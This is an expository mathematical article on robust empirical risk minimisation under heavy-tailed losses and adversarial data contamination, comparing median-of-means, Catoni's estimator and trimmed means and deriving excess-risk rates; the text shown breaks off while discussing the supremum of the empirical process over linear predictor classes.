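# Robust empirical risk minimisation with heavy-tailed losses and adversarial outliers: achievable excess-risk rates

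## The learning problem, the heavy tails and the adversary

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the basic method of statistical learning, chooses from a class of predictors the one with the smallest average loss on a sample of data. It works if the average losses on the sample are close to those the predictors would incur on new data. It can fail when losses are occasionally enormous or when someone has tampered with the data. Robust ERM instead minimises an estimate of the mean loss that a few extreme points cannot move far. Mathieu and Minsker (2021), in *Excess risk bounds in robust empirical risk minimization*, analysed one family of such procedures and bounded how much worse the chosen predictor can be than the best one in the class.

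### Expected loss and excess risk

Let X₁, …, X_N be independent draws from an unknown distribution, let F be the class of predictors, and write ℓ_f(X) ≥ 0 for the loss of predictor f at the data point X. The expected loss of f is L(f) = E ℓ_f(X). Since the learner does not know the distribution, ERM minimises the sample average

L_N(f) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_f(X_i)

over f in F. The target is f*, the predictor in F with the smallest expected loss. It need not be the best function of any kind: if the true relationship is curved and F contains only straight lines, f* is the best line. The excess risk of a chosen predictor f̂ is L(f̂) − L(f*), the price of having picked f̂ instead of f*. Because f̂ depends on the sample, the excess risk is itself random.

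Linear regression under squared loss makes this concrete. A data point is a pair (Z, Y), where Z is a vector of d covariates and Y is a number to predict. The class F contains the functions v·Z with coefficient vectors v of length at most R, and the loss is (Y − v·Z)². Suppose that Y = v*·Z + η, where the noise η has mean zero and is independent of Z. Expanding the square gives

L(v) = E η² + E((v − v*)·Z)²,

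so the excess risk is the second term, the average squared gap between the two predictions.

The simplest case of this problem has a single covariate Z that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. If R is large enough that the constraint does not bind, least squares gives v̂ − v* = (1/N) Σ Z_iη_i, and the excess risk is the square of this error. ERM is a sample mean in this case, so it has the same weaknesses as other sample means.

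Theorists sort excess-risk bounds by how fast they shrink with N. A slow rate is one of order N^(-1/2), and a fast rate is anything quicker, up to N^(-1). With 10,000 points, and constants aside, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001. Fast rates need extra structure, usually the Bernstein condition, which ties the variance of a loss difference to the excess risk. All the bounds of Mathieu and Minsker have the shape

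excess risk ≤ δ̄ + C·(s/N^γ + (O/N)^γ), with γ between 1/2 and 1.

The term δ̄ reflects the size of the class and is often of order d/N. The number s sets the confidence level, O counts the outliers, and C depends on the class and the distribution but not on N.

### What a high-confidence bound says

A bound with confidence parameter s fails with probability of order e^(-s), so a failure probability of 0.0001 corresponds to s ≈ 9.2. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prefer such high-probability bounds to bounds on the average error over all possible samples, because the average can be small even when rare samples give very large errors. For a single mean, the goal is an error of order σ√(s/N), where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. The sample mean achieves this order when the data are Gaussian. Squaring the failure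 probability, say from 0.01 to 0.0001, doubles s and so multiplies the error by only √2.

No estimator can do better in general. Devroye, Lerasle, Lugosi and Oliveira proved this with an argument that Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce, given here up to constants. Take a variable that equals c with probability s/N and 0 otherwise, and a second that equals −c with the same probability and 0 otherwise. In both cases, the chance that all N observations are zero is (1 − s/N)^N ≈ e^(-s). An estimator must return the same number on an all-zero sample whichever distribution produced it. The two means are cs/N and −cs/N, so that number differs from at least one of them by at least cs/N. The standard deviation σ is about c√(s/N), so this error is about σ√(s/N).

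Catoni (2011), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, gives a reason to care about failure probabilities as small as 0.0001 that applies directly to learning. A learner who compares K candidates and wants an overall failure probability of 0.05 may have to require 0.05/K for each candidate, because the failure probabilities can add up. Choosing 10 parameters out of 100 gives K ≈ 1.7·10¹³, and so a failure probability of about 3·10^(-15) per candidate. At that level, the Gaussian-type bound √(2(s + log 2))·σ/√N is about 8 times σ/√N, while a bound that grows like the inverse square root of the failure probability is about 19 million times σ/√N.

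The same contrast appears in bounds on the excess risk. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) describes it for losses that are Lipschitz (their slope is bounded) and strongly convex (they curve upward at least as much as some fixed parabola). Bounding the average excess risk of ERM and then applying Markov's inequality gives a high-probability bound of order e^s/N. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy improved this in 2021 to order s·log(N)/N. At N = 10,000 and failure probability 0.0001, the first expression equals 1 and the second is below 0.01. Both shrink like 1/N up to a logarithm, so giving only the rate in N would leave out most of the difference between them.

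### When only the variance is finite

The standard way to bound the error of a sample mean, when the variables have standard deviation σ and nothing more is assumed, is Chebyshev's inequality. With failure probability e^(-s), the bound is σ/√(N·e^(-s)), or equivalently σe^(s/2)/√N. At N = 10,000 and failure probability 0.0001, the product under the root is exactly 1, so the bound guarantees only that the sample mean lies within one standard deviation of the true mean. The Gaussian-type bound at the same confidence is about 0.045σ, roughly 22 times smaller.

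Catoni proved that Chebyshev's inequality is nearly exact for the sample mean: for each sample size and confidence level, some distribution with the given variance almost attains the bound. The one-covariate regression shows how this affects ERM. Let the noise η equal ±10,000 with total probability 10^(-8), and 0 otherwise, so that its variance is 1. Most samples of 10,000 points contain no noise, and least squares then recovers v* exactly. With probability very close to 0.0001, one observation has noise of ±10,000, so the estimated coefficient is off by 1 and the excess risk is 1. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the excess risk would stay below about 0.002 at that confidence level.

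This distribution was built for one sample size. Catoni points out that the weakness disappears if the distribution stays fixed while N grows, because the central limit theorem then applies, and suggests that this is why it went unnoticed for so long. Bounded kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance) also helps, since the sample mean then behaves like that of Gaussian data down to failure probabilities of about 1/N. At smaller failure probabilities, its error again grows polynomially in the inverse failure probability, like e^(s/4). For 10,000 points, the change comes at a failure probability of around 0.0001, far above the 3·10^(-15) in the model-selection example.

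The sample average keeps some of its reliability under heavy tails because losses are nonnegative, so a rare huge value can only raise it. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, illustrates this asymmetry with a variable whose absolute value is 2√N with probability 1/N² and 1 otherwise. For N = 10,000, the expected square is 1.0004, but with probability of about 0.0001 one of the N draws has absolute value 200 and the average square jumps to about 5. The probability that the average square falls below half its expectation is exponentially small in N.

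*A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) contains a bound for a whole class of unbounded nonnegative losses that works in this favourable direction. It limits how far the expected loss can exceed the ordinary average, for every predictor at once, and the confidence parameter enters only as s^((p−1)/p) when the losses have p moments, with √s at p = 2. For ERM this gives

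L(f̂) ≤ L_N(f̂) + a small term ≤ L_N(f*) + a small term.

The remaining step is to bound L_N(f*) from above in terms of L(f*), which is difficult because one huge loss at f* can lift the sample average far above its expectation. Mendelson obtained sharp bounds for plain ERM with squared loss over convex classes, without assuming bounded functions or fast-decaying tails. However, that analysis needs a noise term to stay small with the required probability, and when the noise is heavy-tailed this can make the bound much weaker at high confidence, as the regression example shows.

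### What the classical theory assumed

Most ERM theory avoided these difficulties by assumption. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, observe that essentially all of it assumed that losses were uniformly bounded or had sub-Gaussian tails, which decay at least as fast as a normal distribution's. Mathieu and Minsker describe the theory as slightly broader, also covering classes whose envelope (the largest loss that any predictor in F incurs at a given data point) has finite exponential moments.

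Mendelson explains that boundedness became a common assumption because it makes two tools available. Talagrand's concentration inequality keeps the largest deviation over a bounded class close to its expected value. Contraction arguments reduce the study of losses to the study of predictors. For squared loss, these arguments need a bounded interval because the slope of x² grows without limit.

Squared loss violates the assumption because at f* the loss is η², which is unbounded even for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise can still satisfy the envelope condition if the covariates are bounded, since E exp(λη²) is finite for small λ. If the tail of η decays only polynomially, that expectation is infinite for every λ > 0. Brownlees and colleagues cite evidence of such power-law tails in asset prices, going back to Mandelbrot and Fama in the early 1960s.

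Squaring also halves the number of finite moments. The loss at f* has p finite moments only if the noise has 2p, so noise with only three finite moments gives a loss with infinite variance. Mathieu and Minsker call a loss heavy-tailed when it has only low-order moments, usually between two and four. Their illustrative result for squared loss therefore assumes that the noise has eight finite moments and that the covariates lie in a bounded set. The moment condition is demanding for a heavy-tailed setting, since even Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, which is hard to tell from a normal curve by eye, violates it.

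This only partly affects ordinary least squares, because the sum of the η_i² is the same for every candidate v and cancels when candidates are compared. That cancellation fails when a nonlinear robust estimate replaces the average, which is one reason the moments of the loss itself matter for robust ERM.

### One bad point, and three kinds of adversary

The damage from an adversarial outlier does not depend on chance. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that moving one observation far enough shifts the sample mean by any desired amount. Least-squares regression is also vulnerable. In the one-covariate problem with v* = 1 and no noise, all 10,000 clean points lie exactly on the line Y = Z. Adding the single point Z = 1, Y = −20,001 changes the least-squares coefficient to (10,000 − 20,001)/10,001 = −1, which flips the sign of every prediction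 and gives an excess risk of 4. A larger sample does not help, because the adversary can choose a larger number.

How much a learner can still achieve depends on what the adversary knows and is allowed to do. Huber's 1964 model is the mildest of the standard ones. Each data point is clean with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise drawn from some other distribution Q. The adversary picks Q before seeing any data, and the bad points are independent of one another. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) identifies this independence as what makes the model weaker than general oblivious contamination, where the adversary also commits in advance.

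Under additive contamination, the adversary inspects the clean sample and then adds arbitrary points. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) treats Huber's model as the oblivious version of this one. Mathieu and Minsker use the adaptive version, in which the adversary sees N clean points and adds O < N outliers, and the learner receives all N + O points without knowing which are outliers. The contamination fraction is ε = O/N. Other papers divide by the size of the combined sample, which gives ε/(1 + ε) and makes little difference when ε is small.

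Under strong contamination, the adversary can inspect the clean sample and replace up to a fraction ε of it. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Li and Neykov, 2026) applies this model to regression. The adversary can change both covariates and responses, and can base those changes on the whole clean sample, the true regression function, and the distributions of the covariates and the noise.

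Mathieu and Minsker assume that the learner knows O/N or an upper bound on it. Kamath reports that knowing this fraction usually matters little for estimation. Underestimating it can be serious in other problems. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied how to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. They constructed cases in which a test tuned to an ε that is slightly too small fails completely, with its two error probabilities summing to nearly 1 as the sample grows.

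### Why replacement is harder

An adversary who replaces points can remove large losses from the sample, while one who only adds points cannot. Suppose that one loss in a hundred equals 100 and the rest are zero, so that the expected loss is 1. A sample of 10,000 then contains about a hundred large losses. An adversary who can replace 200 points can overwrite all the large losses with zeros, and the sample then looks exactly like one from a predictor that never errs.

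Deletion can also make the remaining points dependent. In the additive model, the clean points are still N independent draws, with outliers added. Under replacement, the survivors need only be a subset of the original sample and need not be independent, as de Juan and Mazuelas (2025) stress in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*. If the adversary removes the largest losses, for example, whether a point survives depends on how it ranks among all the others. Theorems about averages of independent variables then no longer apply directly to the survivors. A proof has to start from the full sample before the attack and bound how far changing a limited number of points can move the estimate.

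The size of the gap depends on the problem. It is small for binary hypothesis testing, where Vallinayagam and colleagues showed that Huber contamination at level 2ε is at least as hard, up to a constant factor in the sample size, as an oblivious adversary who may both add and remove points at level ε. Letting the adversary see the data first changes little in that problem. Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that, for statistical tasks in general, adversaries who see the sample and those who do not are equally powerful up to a polynomial increase in sample size, and that some increase is unavoidable. They also explain that seeing the sample helps an adversary less if it can only add points, because the same additions are available whatever the clean sample is, while the effect of removing a given point depends on its value.

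A polynomial increase in sample size matters little in complexity theory but greatly weakens excess-risk rates. The conversion of Blanc and Valiant runs the original algorithm on a random subsample, and their general bound requires a full sample of about the fourth power of the subsample's size. For a method with excess risk of order d/N, the conversion would guarantee only order d/N^(1/4), which is slower than the slow rate. General equivalences of this kind therefore cannot carry a fast rate from a weaker adversary to a stronger one, so a fast rate under replacement needs its own proof.

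## Estimating one mean when some data are corrupted

Robust ERM requires an estimate of the expected loss L(f) for each predictor f. For a fixed f, the losses are N numbers, and the task is to estimate the mean μ of a random variable X with standard deviation σ. Median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean all do this well under heavy tails. Minsker combined median-of-means with truncation like Catoni's, and Mathieu and Minsker build their robust ERM on the resulting family of estimators.

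The eight clean losses 1, 5, 0, 2, 1, 10, 3 and 2 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. If an adversary adds a ninth value of 75, the average rises to 11.

### Median-of-means

This estimator splits the sample at random into k blocks of n points, averages each block and takes the median of the k averages. One split of the nine losses is (1, 5, 0), (2, 75, 1) and (10, 3, 2). The block averages are 2, 26 and 5, so the estimate is 5. It stays at 5 even if the adversary raises the outlier from 75 to 75 million. The outlier still does some harm, because its block has the largest average, which makes the median the larger of the two clean averages. The estimate also depends on the split, ranging from 1.67 to 6 for these nine losses.

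The survey by Lugosi and Mendelson gives a short proof that the method works on clean data when only the variance is finite. A block average has standard deviation σ/√n, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within 2σ/√n of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median can miss by more than 2σ/√n only if at least half of the block averages do, although on average at most a quarter of them should. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of independent events strays from its expectation, bounds the probability of this by e^(-k/8). Taking k = 8s blocks therefore gives

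|estimate − μ| ≤ σ√(32s/N)

with failure probability e^(-s). For 10,000 points and a failure probability of 0.0001, that means 74 blocks and an error of at most about 0.17σ. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only σ for the ordinary average.

The learner needs more blocks when the data contain outliers. Since O outliers can corrupt up to O block averages, the number of blocks k must exceed 2O to guarantee that most blocks are clean. Using more blocks makes each one smaller, so its average is noisier. With k of order εN, each block has about 1/ε points and its average has an error of order σ√ε.

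de Juan and Mazuelas made this argument rigorous for an adversary who replaces points. Changing O points alters at most O block averages, so the median after the attack must lie between the clean averages that ranked O places below and O places above the middle. This holds whatever the adversary does, and it avoids any assumption that the surviving points are independent. With k of order s + εN, the error is at most a constant times σ(√(s/N) + √ε), for contamination fractions up to 0.4.

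### Catoni's estimator

The sample mean is the number y that solves Σ(X_i − y) = 0. Catoni replaced the difference X_i − y with a function that grows more slowly, and solved

Σ ψ((X_i − y)/Δ) = 0.

Here Δ sets the distance at which a point starts to lose influence. The function ψ is nondecreasing and lies between −log(1 − x + x²/2) and log(1 + x + x²/2). Both bounds are close to x near zero, so points near y count almost as they would in an ordinary average. The widest allowed ψ grows logarithmically, while the narrowest stays at log 2 for x ≥ 1.

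The logarithms are there for the proof. Since exp(ψ(x)) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2, the expectation of exp(Σψ((X_i − y)/Δ)) is at most

(1 + (μ − y)/Δ + (σ² + (μ − y)²)/(2Δ²))^N.

This bound depends on X only through its mean and variance, even though the corresponding exponential moment of X may be infinite. By Markov's inequality, the sum is negative at a suitable y slightly above μ, except with probability e^(-s). The solution then lies below that y, and a symmetric argument bounds it from below. With Δ of about σ√(N/(2s)), the error is at most σ√(2s/(N − 2s)), with failure probability 2e^(-s). For 10,000 points and a failure probability of 0.0001, the error bound is about 0.045σ and Δ is about 22σ. No estimator can improve on the constant √2 in general.

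For the nine losses, σ = 3 and s = 2 give Δ ≈ 6. The narrowest ψ then gives an estimate of 3.24 and the widest gives 6.5. If the outlier grows to 75 million, the narrowest ψ still gives 3.24, but the widest gives about 59. A logarithm limits the effect of the large values that a heavy-tailed distribution produces by chance, but an adversary can choose a value whose logarithm is also large, so protection against arbitrary outliers requires a bounded ψ.

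Choosing Δ also requires some knowledge of σ. An upper bound on the variance is enough, and that bound then replaces σ² in the guarantee. If no bound is available, Catoni computes confidence intervals under a range of assumed variances and takes the midpoint of the smallest interval that intersects all the larger ones.

### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean drops the r largest and r smallest values and averages the rest. With r = 1, dropping 0 and 75 from the nine losses leaves seven values with a mean of 3.43. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) studies a variant that moves extreme values to a cut-off instead of dropping them, and uses half of the data to choose the cut-offs. In the example, moving 0 up to 1 and 75 down to 10 gives a mean of 3.89.

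Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved a guarantee for the plain version under strong contamination. They drop r = ⌊εN⌋ + ⌈s + log 4⌉ points at each end. For 10,000 points, 100 of them corrupted, and a failure probability of 0.0001, r is 111. The theory does not reach samples as small as the example, where even s = 2 would mean dropping five of nine points at each end. Write ν_p = (E|X − μ|^p)^(1/p) for the size of the p-th central moment. The error is then at most a constant times

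min over p ≥ 1 of ν_p ε^(1−1/p) + min over 1 ≤ q ≤ 2 of ν_q (s/N)^(1−1/q).

When only the variance is known to be finite, the error bound is σ√ε + σ√(s/N). If higher moments are also finite, the contamination term σ√ε becomes smaller, and the learner does not need to know which moments are finite.

Given the two cut-off values, the clean points between them are independent draws from a distribution with bounded support, so the proof can apply standard inequalities for averages of bounded variables. To handle contamination, it compares the trimmed mean with an asymmetrically trimmed mean of the clean sample. Because r is larger than the number of outliers, an outlier can remain after trimming only if clean values lie beyond it. By Chebyshev's inequality, the cut-offs are typically within a distance of order σ/√ε of μ. A fraction ε of outliers at that distance shifts the average by about ε·σ/√ε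 = σ√ε.

All three estimators have a setting that depends on s. Lugosi and Mendelson explain in their survey that this dependence is unavoidable when only the variance is finite, because no single estimator can then have Gaussian-type errors across a wide range of confidence levels. If the data are clean and the third moment is also finite, a single choice of about √N blocks gives median-of-means Gaussian-type errors at every s up to order √N.

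### A family between Catoni and median-of-means

Minsker (2018), in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, applied truncation to block averages instead of single points. Write X̄_j for the average of block j. The estimate is the y that minimises

Σ_j ρ(√n(X̄_j − y)/Δ),

where the sum runs over the k blocks. A standard choice of ρ is Huber's function, which equals z²/2 for |z| ≤ 1 and |z| − 1/2 beyond that. Other smooth convex functions also work if their slope equals z on [−1, 1] and is constant beyond ±2.

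Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation of the same kind as Catoni's:

Σ_j ρ′(√n(X̄_j − y)/Δ) = 0.

With Huber's function, a block average within Δ/√n of y contributes in proportion to its distance from y, and one farther away contributes +1 or −1. For the block averages 2, 26 and 5 in the example, Δ = 3 gives an estimate of 5, the same as the median. Raising Δ to 6 gives 5.23. Once Δ reaches 26, every block average is within Δ/√n of the estimate, which is then the ordinary average, 11.

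With n = 1, every point is its own block, and the equation is Catoni's with ρ′ in place of ψ. Huber's ρ′ slightly exceeds Catoni's upper bound, so this estimator is close to Catoni's but not a special case of it. The right scale is also similar. Minsker takes Δ = σ√(N/s), which is about 33σ for N = 10,000 and s = 9.2. With Δ = 6, this version gives 3.71 on the nine individual losses.

With large blocks and Δ near σ, the estimator resembles median-of-means. The scaled deviation √n(X̄_j − μ) has standard deviation σ, so a block more than roughly one standard deviation from the centre contributes only the sign of its deviation. Many blocks are that far away. As Δ shrinks to zero, every block contributes only its sign, and the estimate becomes the median of the block means.

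### Truncation and symmetry as controls on bias

Capping the influence of large deviations can introduce a bias. If X is skewed to the right, the cap cuts more from the upper tail than from the lower one, and the estimate tends to fall below μ. This bias would not arise if the distribution of X̄_j were symmetric about μ, because ρ′ is odd and its expectation at y = μ would be zero.

Either a large Δ or large blocks can keep the bias of Minsker's estimator small. When Δ is large, ρ′ equals the identity for almost all values, so the estimator is nearly unbiased, like an ordinary average. Large blocks help because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many draws is close to normal, and so almost symmetric, even if X is skewed.

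The quantity G(n,Δ) measures the bias that remains. Let g(t,n) bound the difference between the distribution function of √n(X̄_j − μ) at t and that of a normal variable with the same variance. Minsker defines

G(n,Δ) = ∫₀^∞ g(Δ(1/2 + t), n) dt.

The integral starts at Δ/2 because replacing the block average with its normal counterpart can change the expectation of ρ′ only through values in the tails. This is because the two have the same mean and z − ρ′(z) is zero for |z| ≤ 1. Minsker shows that the change is at most 2G(n,Δ) for y within Δ/(2√n) of μ.

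If X has 2 + δ finite moments, with 0 < δ ≤ 1, then g(t,n) is at most a constant times E|X − μ|^(2+δ)/(n^(δ/2) t^(2+δ)). Integrating this gives

G(n,Δ) ≤ C·E|X − μ|^(2+δ)/(Δ^(2+δ) n^(δ/2)).

Increasing either n or Δ reduces the bound. With three finite moments, doubling Δ divides it by eight, and doubling n divides it by about 1.4.

To turn G into an error in the mean, note that moving y by a small amount changes a typical term by √n/Δ times that amount. The bias of the estimate is therefore of order ΔG(n,Δ)/√n. The same calculation gives the effect of outliers. They spoil at most O of the k = N/n blocks, each spoiled block changes the sum by at most a constant, and the estimate moves by at most order (O/k)·Δ/√n = Δ√n·O/N. Minsker's theorem for additive contamination, applied to one mean with Δ ≥ σ, puts these parts together:

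|estimate − μ| ≤ C(σ√(s/N) + Δ√n·(s + O)/N + ΔG(n,Δ)/√n),

with failure probability 2e^(-s). It requires G(n,Δ) and (s + O)/k to be below a small constant.

The bound shows how n and Δ trade off. Let M = Δ/σ and κ = E|X − μ|^(2+δ)/σ^(2+δ). Up to constants, contamination costs σε·M√n and the bias is at most σκ/(M√n)^(1+δ). Both depend on n and Δ only through the product M√n, so a learner can use larger blocks or a larger Δ to the same effect. The two costs balance when M√n = (κ/ε)^(1/(2+δ)), and the error from contamination and bias is then of order

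σκ^(1/(2+δ)) ε^((1+δ)/(2+δ)).

If ε = 0.01, the data have three finite moments, and κ and the constants are set to 1, the best value of M√n is about 4.6. The learner can reach it using blocks of one point with Δ = 4.6σ, or blocks of about 22 points with Δ = σ. Both choices give an error of order 0.046σ, compared with 0.1σ for the rate √ε.

The improvement stops at δ = 1, where the exponent is 2/3, because the normal approximation does not in general get better than order 1/√n when more moments exist. Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, point out that Minsker's contamination bound covers only p between 2 and 3. With n = 1, a direct calculation covers every p > 1. Truncating single points at distance Δ changes the mean by at most E|X − μ|^p/Δ^(p−1), while the outliers add an error of about εΔ. Balancing these gives ν_p ε^(1−1/p),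 as for the trimmed mean. But the learner has to know the right Δ, which is ν_p ε^(-1/p), whereas the trimmed mean's cut-offs are computed from the data.

### What contamination must cost

The rate ε^(1−1/p) is the best possible. The proof again uses two distributions with different means that lead to the same data. Minsker gives the proof for Huber's model, so the limit also applies to stronger adversaries.

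Suppose that X equals c with probability ε/(1 − ε) and is 0 otherwise, and that the contamination replaces each observation by −c with probability ε. An observed value is then c with probability ε, −c with probability ε, and 0 otherwise. The observed data have the same distribution if X instead equals −c with probability ε/(1 − ε) and the contamination consists of values of c. The true means in the two cases are εc/(1 − ε) and −εc/(1 − ε), so any estimate must differ from at least one of them by about εc or more.

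The assumption on the tails limits how large c can be. The variance of X is about εc², so a standard deviation of σ allows c = σ/√ε. Moving a mass of ε that far shifts the mean by

ε·σ/√ε = σ√ε.

If X has p finite moments, then E|X − μ|^p is about εc^p, so c can be ν_p ε^(-1/p), which gives a shift of ν_p ε^(1−1/p). With 1% contamination, the unavoidable error is about 0.1σ if X has two finite moments and 0.03ν₄ if it has four. More data cannot reduce this error, because it does not depend on the sample size. Minsker stated the result for p between 2 and 3, and Oliveira and Resende note that the same proof works for every p > 1.

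An adversary who can replace points has another attack, which works on any given distribution. Lugosi and Mendelson consider an adversary who lowers every observation above q to q, where q is the level that X exceeds with probability ε/2. With high probability, this takes fewer changes than the adversary is allowed. The altered sample has the same distribution as a clean sample from min(X, q), so it is impossible to tell from the data whether an attack took place. The unavoidable error is the expected amount by which X exceeds q. For some sub-Gaussian distributions this is of order σε√log(1/ε), which the trimmed mean matches.

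Chance alone causes an error of order σ√(s/N), so the best possible error under finite variance is of order σ(√ε + √(s/N)). The two terms are equal when O = s. At a failure probability of 0.0001, the first nine outliers therefore increase the error by at most a constant factor, whatever the sample size.

### Why median-of-means gains less from light tails

De Juan and Mazuelas proved that median-of-means matches these limits when the tails are heavy. It attains the best possible order of error, which is √ε under finite variance and ε^(r/(1+r)) with only 1 + r finite moments, where 0 < r < 1. Its tolerance for outliers does not fall as the tails get heavier, whereas known guarantees for Catoni's estimator cover contamination up to 0.36 under finite variance but only 0.16 when r = 0.1.

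Lighter tails change how the error depends on ε. The table gives the order in ε of the error that remains however large the sample is. Sub-exponential tails decay at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution.

| Clean distribution | Best possible | Median-of-means | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + r moments | ε^(r/(1+r)) | ε^(r/(1+r)) | ε^(r/(1+r)) |
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε |
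| Sub-exponential | at most ε log(1/ε) | ε^(2/3) | ε log(1/ε) |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^(2/3) | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Gaussian | ε | ε | ε√log(1/ε) |

At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01 and ε√log(1/ε) is about 0.0026. For sub-exponential data, de Juan and Mazuelas proved that median-of-means attains order ε^(2/3) and that no number of blocks improves this order in general. Their upper bound also covers sub-Gaussian data, but the evidence that it cannot be improved there is experimental.

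The cause is skewness, because a block average has mean μ but its median generally differs from μ when X is skewed. For blocks of moderate size, the gap is about γσ/(6n), where γ is the skewness (the third central moment divided by σ³). Larger blocks shrink this gap but increase the error from outliers. O outliers can shift the median by O places among the k averages, which moves it by up to about 2.5σε√n. The sum of the two errors is smallest, of order σε^(2/3), when n is of order ε^(-2/3). For exponentially distributed losses (γ = 2) and ε = 0.001, the best block size is about 41 and the sum is about 0.024σ. Lighter tails do not help, because a distribution can have very light tails and still be skewed.

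This agrees with Minsker's bound, where δ = 1 also gave the exponent 2/3. It also explains when median-of-means does better. If a sub-Gaussian distribution matches a Gaussian in its first m moments, with m ≥ 3, the error falls to order ε^(m/(m+1)). The error falls to order ε for symmetric distributions whose quantiles do not rise too steeply near the median, including some heavy-tailed ones such as Student's t. Losses are nonnegative and often strongly skewed, so these cases will seldom apply to them directly.

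Reaching the better orders also requires a different number of blocks from the one that is optimal under finite variance, which is slightly more than 2εN when the sample is large. De Juan and Mazuelas showed that, with that number, an adversary can force an error of order σ√ε for every distribution with a finite third moment, including the Gaussian. A learner who uses median-of-means, unlike one who uses the trimmed mean, must therefore decide in advance how heavy the tails are.

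### Robustness to an adversary also protects against heavy tails

In the best possible error, the term √(s/N) is the term √ε with s/N in place of ε. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024) proved a general theorem that explains this resemblance in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*. The theorem covers any estimation problem with independent, identically distributed data, including linear regression.

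Suppose a deterministic estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 0.9, even after an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the sample. Then on clean data it gives an acceptable answer, by the same criterion, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(-ε²N). For the mean of a distribution with finite variance σ², an answer is acceptable if its error is at most of order σ(√ε + 1/√N).

In the proof, a sample is safe if the estimator's answer is acceptable after any change to at most εN of its points. A random sample is assumed to be safe with probability at least 0.9. By a classical concentration result, all but a fraction 2e^(-ε²N) of samples can then be turned into a safe sample by changing at most εN points. An adversary could have produced any of these samples from a safe one, so the estimator's answer on each is acceptable.

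The estimator has to be deterministic because a randomised one could fail 5% of the time through its internal randomness, whatever the data. Such an estimator could still succeed with probability 0.9 against an adversary, but never with probability above 0.95.

The theorem is strongest when ε is a fixed constant. With N = 10,000 points and ε = 0.05, the failure probability is below 10^(-10). With ε = 0.01, the exponent ε²N is 1, so the bound is useless. A failure probability of 0.0001 requires ε ≈ 0.031, which allows an error of order 0.18σ. The direct analyses of median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean give an error of order √(s/N)·σ, or about 0.03σ. The reduction therefore recovers the optimal error only at failure probabilities that are exponentially small in N.

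Conversely, an estimator that is optimal under heavy tails need not be robust to adversarial outliers. Catoni's estimator with the widest ψ has optimal errors under heavy tails, yet a single large enough outlier can move it arbitrarily far. For means in high dimensions, Cherapanamjeri and Lee constructed estimators that are optimal under heavy tails but highly vulnerable to adversarial data. Any procedure that preprocesses a corrupted sample so that every optimal heavy-tailed estimator works on it must therefore remove or neutralise nearly all the harmful outliers itself.

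## From one mean to a whole class of predictors: the slow rates

Robust ERM computes an estimate L̂(f) of the expected loss for every predictor f in F, and picks the predictor f̂ with the smallest estimate. The excess risk of f̂ splits into three parts:

L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L̂(f̂)] + [L̂(f̂) − L̂(f*)] + [L̂(f*) − L(f*)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because f̂ minimises L̂. Each of the other two is at most the largest error that the estimate makes anywhere in F. Therefore

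L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ 2 sup_f |L̂(f) − L(f)|.

This holds for any estimate, including the ordinary average. It cannot give a fast rate, because even for a single predictor the estimate is typically off by about σ/√N. It is still useful because it reduces the learning problem to bounding the worst mean-estimation error over F.

### Why accuracy for each predictor is not enough

The bounds for a single mean apply to any predictor fixed in advance, such as f*. They do not apply to f̂, which depends on the sample, and robust ERM can fail for this reason even without heavy tails or outliers. Suppose that X is uniform on [0, 1]. Let F contain one predictor whose loss is always 1/2 and, for every finite set A of points, a predictor whose loss is 0 on A and 1 elsewhere. For each fixed predictor, the estimated loss equals the expected loss with probability one. But for one of the predictors, A is the sample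 itself. Its loss is 0 at every data point, so the average, the median-of-means and the trimmed mean are all 0. Robust ERM therefore ranks it above the predictor with loss 1/2, and the excess risk is 1/2 for every sample size.

If F contains only K predictors, adding up K failure probabilities solves the problem. Brownlees and colleagues do this for Catoni's estimator, which replaces s with s + log K. With 10,000 points, a million predictors and an overall failure probability of 0.0001, the error bound rises from about 0.045σ to about 0.07σ. This method doesn't work for an infinite class. It also ignores that similar predictors have similar losses, and so tend to have similar errors.

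A better measure of the size of the class is the expected supremum of the empirical process,

W = E sup_f |(1/N) Σ (ℓ_f(X_i) − L(f))|,

where the X_i are the clean data. For each sample, the supremum finds the predictor whose average loss is farthest from its expected loss. W is the size of that gap, averaged over samples. It is large when the class can adapt to accidental features of the sample, and in the example above it equals 1 for every N. (Mathieu and Minsker write the term without the absolute value. The version here, which Oliveira and Resende use, is at least as large.)

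For linear functions v·Z with coefficient vectors of length at most R, Minsker's calculation gives W ≤ R√(tr Σ/N), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the d covariates. If each variance is 1, the bound is R√(d/N), which is 0.05 for R = 1, d = 25 covariates and N = 10,000 points. A contraction argument extends the bound, up to constants, to losses whose slope in the prediction is bounded.

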